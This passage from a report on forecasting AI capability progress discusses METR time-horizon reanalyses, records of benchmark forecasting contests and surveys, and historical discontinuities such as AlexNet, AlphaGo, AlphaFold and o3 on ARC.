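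Nguyen and Fithian checked that the spline was not merely fitting noise by predicting results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The spline and a more elaborate version that gives each task its own difficulty both did better on all twelve measures of accuracy than a version of METR's curve that had itself outperformed METR's standard one. The gain came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes estimates of the current frontier.

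It also leaves the exponential trend intact. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's underlying ability directly, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures the human time on its axis. The bigger problem for forecasting is that we don't know how difficulty rises with human time beyond the suite's longest tasks, at about 30 hours. If it barely rises there too, horizons could grow sharply with little gain in ability, and if it rises steeply, they could stall while models keep improving.

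The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By contrast, METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project, because the people it hires come to each task with little background.

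The doubling time is more robust because horizons are plotted on a log scale. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the line moves up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose METR's times are right for 5-minute tasks but half as long as they should be for 5-hour tasks, because it gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. Published progress from 5 minutes to 5 hours would then really be progress from 5 minutes to 10 hours. That is 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, so the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that could not be tested with the public data.

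METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, doubts that these trends are independent confirmation, because many of the tests also rely on guessed human times and developers train their models heavily for all of them. In some fields, human time is a poor guide to AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and a later study with a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On Project Euler, a collection of math problems for programmers, the method ranked models sensibly, but *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) cautions that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

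### Dating a score on a particular test

The index can produce a threshold date for a single benchmark. If the best model now scores p₀, the target is p*, and the index grows by g units a year, the formula for the expected score gives

years to target = (logit(p*) − logit(p₀)) / (αg)

The time a benchmark score takes to rise from one level to another depends on the benchmark's slope, α, but not on its difficulty, which cancels out. With g = 0.55, going from 25% to 90% takes about 6/α years, which is three years for a slope of 2, two years for a slope of 3 and one year for a slope of 6.

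This is the ordinary log-odds projection with the pace a set to αg. The advantage is that the forecaster can estimate g from dozens of tests, rather than from a few frontier scores on one test, and can estimate α from the scores of weaker models. The forecaster still has to assume a ceiling.

The method's estimates are worst for new tests with no history, where they would be most useful. Most models score near zero on a new, hard test, so their scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve and contain little information about its slope. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for the same reason. A forecaster using those estimates would predict dates that are too late.

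A single capability number also does not capture specialization. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The date when the frontier reaches 90% on either test may therefore depend on which company is ahead, and the index does not predict that. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. This is accurate enough to place a test on the scale, but errors for individual models can still be large.

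The two scales correlate better with each other than either does with most single tests. Ho and colleagues used the index to predict the logarithm of METR's horizon and got an R² of 0.85, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data had a median of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its scores predicted horizons worse than guessing the average every time, even though both measure work on software. By their formula, an index gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. The trend on one general scale therefore allows a reasonable guess about the other, but a guess about a particular programming test may be far off.

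To convert a time horizon into a test score, a forecaster needs to know how long the test's tasks take people. Suppose half of them take 30 minutes and half take eight hours, and a model's odds of success halve each time task length doubles. A model with an eight-hour horizon should complete 94% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones, for a score of 72%. Reaching 90% requires a horizon of about 35 hours, or 2.1 more doublings. That takes nine months if the horizon doubles every 131 days and fourteen months if it doubles every 196.

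This calculation works only if the tasks are as hard for AI as METR's tasks of the same length. If models' horizons on this kind of work are a quarter as long, the 90% date comes two doublings later, or nine months at the faster pace. Most benchmarks also lack human times. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to estimate them from models' results. Its method infers how difficult each task is from which models complete it, then uses tasks that people have already done to convert difficulty into human time. This would avoid a new human study for each benchmark, but the estimates would be only as good as the link between human time and difficulty for AI, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be uneven even within METR's own suite.

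## Forecasting contests and surveys

People who forecast a benchmark score can weigh several trends instead of relying on one curve or index, consider what developers are working on, and leave room for surprises. Contests and surveys that record forecasts in advance make it possible to check how accurate such forecasts are. They also avoid a weakness of back-tests, because nobody can change a recorded forecast after seeing the answer.

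### The 2021 contest and the MATH surprise

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. Of the other two, one tested whether models could recognize actions in videos, and the other tested whether they could classify images altered to fool them. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. They gave a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the scoring rule rewarded them for reporting their true beliefs.

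When the forecasts were made, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they gave almost no chance to a score above 20%. On June 30, 2022, Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. Measured in log-odds, the score rose almost four times as much as they had predicted.

Google announced Minerva on the day the contest question resolved. If it had waited one more day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and forecasters would have slightly overestimated progress on MATH.

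The central forecast for MMLU was 57.1%. Gopher passed that before the end of 2021, and Chinchilla's 67.5% was also far in the tail of the forecasts, so the result did not depend on the choice of a particular date. The errors on the other two benchmarks were smaller. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than predicted, and resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

Other people would probably have forecast progress on MATH no better. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts too optimistic, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that scale alone would not be enough if the trend continued. For Minerva, Google did more than increase model size. It gave a large language model extra training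 on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and took a majority vote among many answers to each problem.

Forecasters also had only a couple of early MATH results to extrapolate from. One reader of the contest results suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters could not have predicted Minerva's result from that history, but it would have justified giving a large jump more than a negligible chance.

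Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made the forecasts look worse than they might have been. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit. He thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without this limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would exceed 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022. The format may therefore explain some of the error on MMLU, but it explains little of the error on MATH.

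### A better second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Both results were close to the middle of his distributions, but two results are too few to show that a forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

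Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. On MATH, he had expected only some of the possible improvements he listed to happen, but most did. He had also forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, which raises scores further. Both errors lowered his forecast, but he had also ignored the possibility that the next record-setting model would have less specialized math training than Minerva, which raised it.

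The contest rules affected the official score as much as some of these improvements did. The 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on worked solutions. The same researchers had a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it broke the rules on training data. The rules also banned calculators, and in August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code. A forecaster could have correctly predicted how well AI would soon do on these problems and still missed the official score by about 15 points.

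The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where their median forecast for a year later was 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that using two existing models, Minerva for some subjects and Chinchilla for others, would already give 74.2%.

One participant thought Hypermind's display of current scores may have anchored less informed forecasters to low numbers. The same participant did not forecast on the MMLU question after seeing GPT-4's result months before it was public.

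*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. *Superforecasters* are people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. The evidence that researchers improved is thin because almost none of them had registered forecasts in the first year. Steinhardt's impression of their earlier views came mostly from informal conversations. He thought the difference might come partly from effort and partly from which experts chose to register forecasts.

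### The persuasion tournament

A larger comparison of experts and superforecasters began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, then tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI outcomes that later happened. Three are scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts), and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

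| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single outcome that a forecaster gave a 9% chance is not strong evidence of a bad forecast. Four such outcomes would be strong evidence if they were independent, but the same improvements in language models raised all four results. A forecaster who misjudged the general pace of progress in 2022 would be wrong on every row of the table. The experts' higher probabilities are still evidence that they judged that pace better.

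Some superforecasters may have been working with old information. In the first stage, where the median forecast was made around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% on June 30. By the final stage, around October, some participants were citing Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts by then, but they still gave too little probability to the scores that followed.

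The participants overestimated progress in at least one technology, the capture of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons a year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved.

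Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. This result is weaker evidence for extrapolating benchmark scores than it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, for example, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

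### Opposite errors in the Metaculus tournament

Averaging results over many kinds of question can also hide a bias. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. For each, an analyst calculated how much of the crowd's probability lay below the actual result. If a crowd has no bias, these shares should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

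The crowd's forecasts were unbiased over all the questions together, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could have been chance. For forecasting test scores, the bias on benchmarks matters more than the lack of bias overall, since some of the other questions had little to do with AI progress. For example, several concerned supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations, and shortages after the pandemic affected some questions about chip prices.

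The crowd was modestly accurate, with an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions that asked for a number. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and each additional point means twice as much probability near the true answer. On average, the crowd put about 1.6 times as much probability there as an even spread would have.

A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. The crowd beat an even spread of probability on only about 70% of questions, but the employee warned against reading much into that figure. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would beat an even spread only two-thirds of the time, because unlikely totals sometimes come up. The early closing dates may explain some of the low average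 score, but they do not explain why the errors on benchmarks tended to go in one direction.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The bias was much less consistent in AI Digest's survey for 2025, in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of the year. Its benchmarks included OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath, several hundred very hard math problems with answers that a program can check. The table uses results that Epoch AI compiled. Where there are two starting scores, the second includes o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

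| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point |

On every benchmark, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than the latest score available when forecasting began. The advantage was large on FrontierMath and OSWorld but only about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

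The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath involved some luck, because it combined two groups of forecasts that were each less accurate. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low among those made before o3 and about 10% too high among those made after. Epoch AI's analyst had considered a score as high as 75% reasonable, partly because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, but models did not solve the problems strictly in order of difficulty.

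Some people predicted RE-Bench scores higher than the maximum possible, which is about 1.82 averaged across its seven tasks, according to the survey's own background information. They had apparently extended a trend without checking for a ceiling. The median forecast was still within the possible range because a few extreme answers have little effect on a median.

Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 127 and 149 people gave a usable interval for each benchmark. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 81% over the five benchmarks. This average is weak evidence of good calibration because the hundreds of intervals were all judged against the same five outcomes. If Cybench had ended the year at 65%, many more intervals would have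 contained the result. Only 58% of intervals contained the combined revenue of three AI companies, for which the median forecast was about half the actual figure.

AI Digest found most of the participants through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a random sample of experts. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as the rest.

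Detailed forecasts of rapid progress could still be too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that Lifland helped write, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

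That figure depends on how one averages. The project gave each category of prediction equal weight because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. By all three figures, progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, but the difference between 65% and 84% is large for anyone using the result to correct a later date.

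### Forecasts for 2026

In 2026, forecasters more often underestimated the pace of progress. On January 14, Cotra predicted that METR's longest 50% time horizon, then just under five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate because the recent trend might be faster. Cotra's 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was about 40.

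On March 5, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. A single doubling in the remaining ten months would bring it to 24 hours. Because the 12-hour estimate had such a wide interval, Cotra also considered the model's results on the suite's longest tasks. It had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by December. That requires the horizon to double about every three and a half months from 12 hours in February, which is within the range of METR's estimates for recent models.

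It may be hard to tell whether either forecast was right, because both are well above 16 hours, the limit for reliable measurement that METR gave in May. Cotra partly foresaw this in January, noting that a result at the 80th percentile would probably be too long for METR to measure accurately. If researchers cannot distinguish 24 hours from 100 with a test, they can still use it to find that 12 hours was too low, but not by how much.

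The starting point also moved during a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. The survey asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

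Most of the gain that the panel predicted for the rest of the year had therefore happened before anyone answered. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, almost two weeks before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published its measurement of the model. A forecaster who started from the latest known model instead of the latest measured one would have made a higher forecast.

The panel's longer forecasts suggest that many experts also expected progress to slow. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. If 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, that is about six months at one doubling every 131 days, or nine months at one every 196 days. Extending the measured trend at either pace gives a date between late 2026 and early 2027. That is years before the experts'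 median, though they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports larger errors on other benchmarks. In August 2025, as a member of the same panel, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most other panelists' forecasts.

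The FrontierMath result also exceeded Cotra's forecast from January 2026. Extending the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index implied a score of about 85% on the benchmark's original problems by December, but Cotra expected closer to 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark. Models scored above both figures three months early, so the extrapolation was closer.

Forecasters did even worse on mathematics that benchmarks don't cover. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because problems that need new ideas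 might have been much harder for AI than problems with known answers. Past benchmark scores could not have shown how much harder they were.

Forecasts of everyday milestones did better. In January, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Cotra's August review, *hurtling through 2026* (2026), judged that AI had done two of the easier tasks (beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad) and had probably done a third (making a simple visual novel). Of the harder tasks, AI seemed to have done only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and even that was debatable because the models explained their proofs poorly.

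Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But the original probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December. By mid-August, about three of the easier tasks and one disputed harder one were done, which is not far from that. AI clearly progressed faster in mathematics than forecast, but it was still far from being able to organize a wedding, one of the harder tasks. Cotra also notes that the tasks had to be easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

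### Why the forecasts missed

Too little trust in trends accounts for at most a fifth of the survey's error on Cybench, although it is the most common explanation. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that participants gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that many described the test as hard without extending its past scores. Extending them would have helped only slightly, because the fitted curve in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* was only 4 points above the survey's median.

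Other participants expected companies to keep high Cybench scores quiet, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This guess was reasonable but wrong, and it probably lowered some forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, participants correctly saw that companies were competing to report high scores, but they overestimated progress. Forecasters therefore cannot infer how high a score will be just from what a company wants to report.

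Outdated starting scores can explain some errors but not others. They clearly lowered the panel's forecasts of time horizons in 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, some people started from 55% because AI Digest didn't update its background information until several weeks after the survey opened. This should have made their forecasts too low, but the overall median was too high. Many participants expected the score to climb quickly through the steep part of the S-curve, but it rose only 9 points from o3's level.

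Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%.

### Better forecasters or easier trends

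Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate than those for 2022, but this does not show that forecasters became more skilled. Different people answered different questions, and the later forecasters had more evidence. In 2021, there were hardly any MATH scores to extrapolate. By the end of 2024, forecasters had years of results from related tests and published estimates of how fast models were improving.

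Comparing the survey with fitted curves helps separate the two explanations. The survey's median was within 4 points of the curve on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, so human judgment made little difference there. On RE-Bench, the survey's forecast of 1.1 was far closer to the final score of 1.13 than the curve's 0.73. However, that curve assumed little elicitation effort, while the survey asked for the best result anyone would report. The participants may have been better at predicting how hard people would try to raise the score, which past scores alone do not show.

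Some forecasters seem to have changed their views. In 2022, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to rapid progress on all four AI outcomes in the persuasion tournament. By 2026, they expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did. Individuals have also erred in both directions. Lifland's 2022 forecast for MATH was far too low, while the scenario he helped write predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey despite overestimating most of the benchmarks, then underestimated progress at the start of 2026.

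AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched another AI Digest survey, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Scoring the 2026 forecasts against both fitted curves and the 2025 participants' record would be a fairer test of skill than comparing results from two years with different questions.

FrontierMath shows how much even a careful forecaster depends on the choice of trend. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 drew a line in log-odds through the latest score, 40.7%, and one score from about a year earlier. If the earlier score was o3's 24%, the line gives about 55% for September 2026. If it was the 2% that models had scored just before o3, the line gives about 90%, close to the actual 94%. The two earlier scores were only weeks apart, and most people would have chosen o3's, the more recent one.

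## Historical jumps and stalls

The choice between those two lines matters because OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% in a single announcement. Forecasters cannot tell from a curve fitted to past scores when such a jump will come, so they need a rough estimate of how common jumps are. That requires a way to compare jumps in things as different as test scores, ships and explosives.

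### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It divides the gain by that rate, then subtracts the years that passed. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. A new result of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, a *discontinuity* of 95 years.

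The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on the scale. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons then raised it to about 4,500. On a linear trend, that gain equals three million years of progress. If progress is exponential instead, the earlier rate was two doublings per thousand years, and the jump of about 11 doublings equals roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts' own figure is about 7,000. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump on either scale, but a smaller gain might count as a jump on one scale and not the other.

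AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 of them had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In many cases the earlier trend was too messy for the jump to mean much. Only 12 trends had a clear jump of a century or more, and ten events caused all of these. About 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps.

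Some jumps come from progress that the chosen measure did not capture. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they did not affect the record crossing speed because they could not fly far enough. When their range reached the width of the ocean, the record rose about fourfold. Plotting the speed and range of airplanes separately would have given years of warning.

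After a jump, progress may return to its old pace, speed up or stop. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in ship size. Grace reports that nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. By contrast, a superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in operating temperature, and the record then rose about 14 times as fast as before.

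### Image recognition in 2012

The best-known jump in modern AI looks modest on this measure. In ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs labeled photographs, the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%, while every other team's error rate was still at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates the size of the jump on three scales.

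| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Size of jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3 years |
| Base-2 logarithm of the error percentage | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 6 years |

AI Impacts concludes that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity on any of these scales. But the trend on the first scale was 2.4 points a year, so even a perfect score in 2012 would have been less than ten years ahead of it. A maximum score and a short history limit how large a jump can appear on a test, so a jump equal to only a few years of progress is weak evidence that little happened.

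AlexNet also began a faster trend. The ImageNet error rate fell by about 9% of its value in 2011 and by 36% in 2012. It then fell by an average of 35% a year, reaching 4.5% by 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. A forecaster who accepted the 2012 result but expected the old pace to resume would have predicted an error rate of about 13% for 2015, almost three times the actual rate.

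The contest scores did not indicate that any of this would happen. With only two earlier years of data, a forecaster could draw a trend line but could not tell whether it was reliable.

### Chess, where the trend was right

Chess programs, by contrast, improved steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Elo ratings of the best programs on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. The largest jump in the ratings equaled only four years of progress at the earlier rate, and it came in 2008, when a strong new program and faster test computers arrived together.

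IBM's Deep Blue made front-page news in 1997 when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov had won their 1996 match by 4 to 2. Taken at face value, those scores put Deep Blue 120 Elo points behind Kasparov in 1996 and 58 ahead in 1997. Six games are far too few to measure a rating precisely, but the two matches show how a moderate improvement can turn a clear loss into a win. People paid more attention to who won than to the change in rating. Many also regarded chess as a sign of general intelligence, so the win seemed to them more significant than another year of steady gains.

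Forecasters could do well by extrapolating the progress of chess programs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did this in 1990 and predicted that a computer would beat the best human by 2000. In 1958, when there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and they were wrong by about three decades.

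The Swedish list makes progress look slightly more regular than it was. It covers only programs running on ordinary computers, so it leaves out Deep Blue, which used specially built chips.

### Go and protein structure

Go programs were much weaker than chess programs, and experts expected them to stay behind professionals for years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that beating a top player without a handicap might take ten years. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 to 1.

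Earlier handicap games, in which the weaker Go player starts with extra stones, would have predicted AlphaGo's victories better than the experts' guess of ten years. In August 2008, the program MoGo beat a professional with nine stones, and in March 2012, Zen beat one with four. A straight line through those results reaches an even game in early 2015. Progress then seemed to stall, and Crazy Stone still needed four stones in March 2014. A line from the 2008 game to that one reaches an even game in late 2018. AlphaGo's victories fell between the two dates. Both projections are rough, because they rely on single games against different opponents and stones are not equal units of skill.

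AlphaGo looks like a large jump when measured in Elo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated the rival program Crazy Stone at 1,929 and AlphaGo at 3,140. A player 1,211 points ahead would win about 999 games in 1,000. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* records that AI Impacts had listed Go as a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. AlphaGo did use far more computing power, but running it on many machines added only about 250 points. On a single machine it scored 2,890, still far ahead of its rivals.

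Progress in predicting protein structure stalled for a long time before it jumped. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. A score of 100 means a near-perfect match. On the hardest proteins, the best typical score had changed little for a decade and was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 58.9 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020.

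Anyone who extrapolated from the decade of slow progress would have missed both the 2018 and 2020 results. The 2018 contest was still useful for forecasting 2020. Extending the rise from 2016 to 2018 predicts a 2020 score of 78 on a straight line and 76 in log-odds, about ten points too low. The next two teams in 2018 had scored around 52, so much of that year's gain came from methods that had spread through the field, and forecasters had good reason to expect further gains.

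The size of the second jump in years is almost arbitrary, because it depends on dividing the gain by an assumed rate of progress, and a rate close to zero makes almost any gain look enormous. At the pace of 2016 to 2018, the 28-point gain would have taken three years. It took two, so the discontinuity was one year. At half a point a year, a rate chosen to represent the stall, the same gain would have taken 56 years, and the discontinuity would have been 54 years.

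### o3 and the ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. Its creator, François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

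At 1.25 points a year, the rise from 5% to 75.7% would have taken 57 years. But that rate is based on GPT-3 and GPT-4o, which were never the best systems on this test. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules had reached about 20% in 2020. By late 2024, o1 had scored 32%, and a method that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an evolutionary search had reached 53%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. The best score had therefore risen by about 7 points a year, and at that rate o3's gain over the previous best would have taken about three years. This comparison is rough because the systems did not all face the same puzzles or computing limits, but most of the 57 years still come from tracking only one kind of model.

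OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI's public practice puzzles before ARC Prize tested it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, so forecasters could not assume it would match the announced score.

ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, are now saturated. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small games that have no instructions, and every leading model scored under 1% when the benchmark came out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were released later, still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

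GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had given some warning. The rise from 0.5% to 7.8% looked trivial in percentage points, but in log-odds it was almost as large as the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%.

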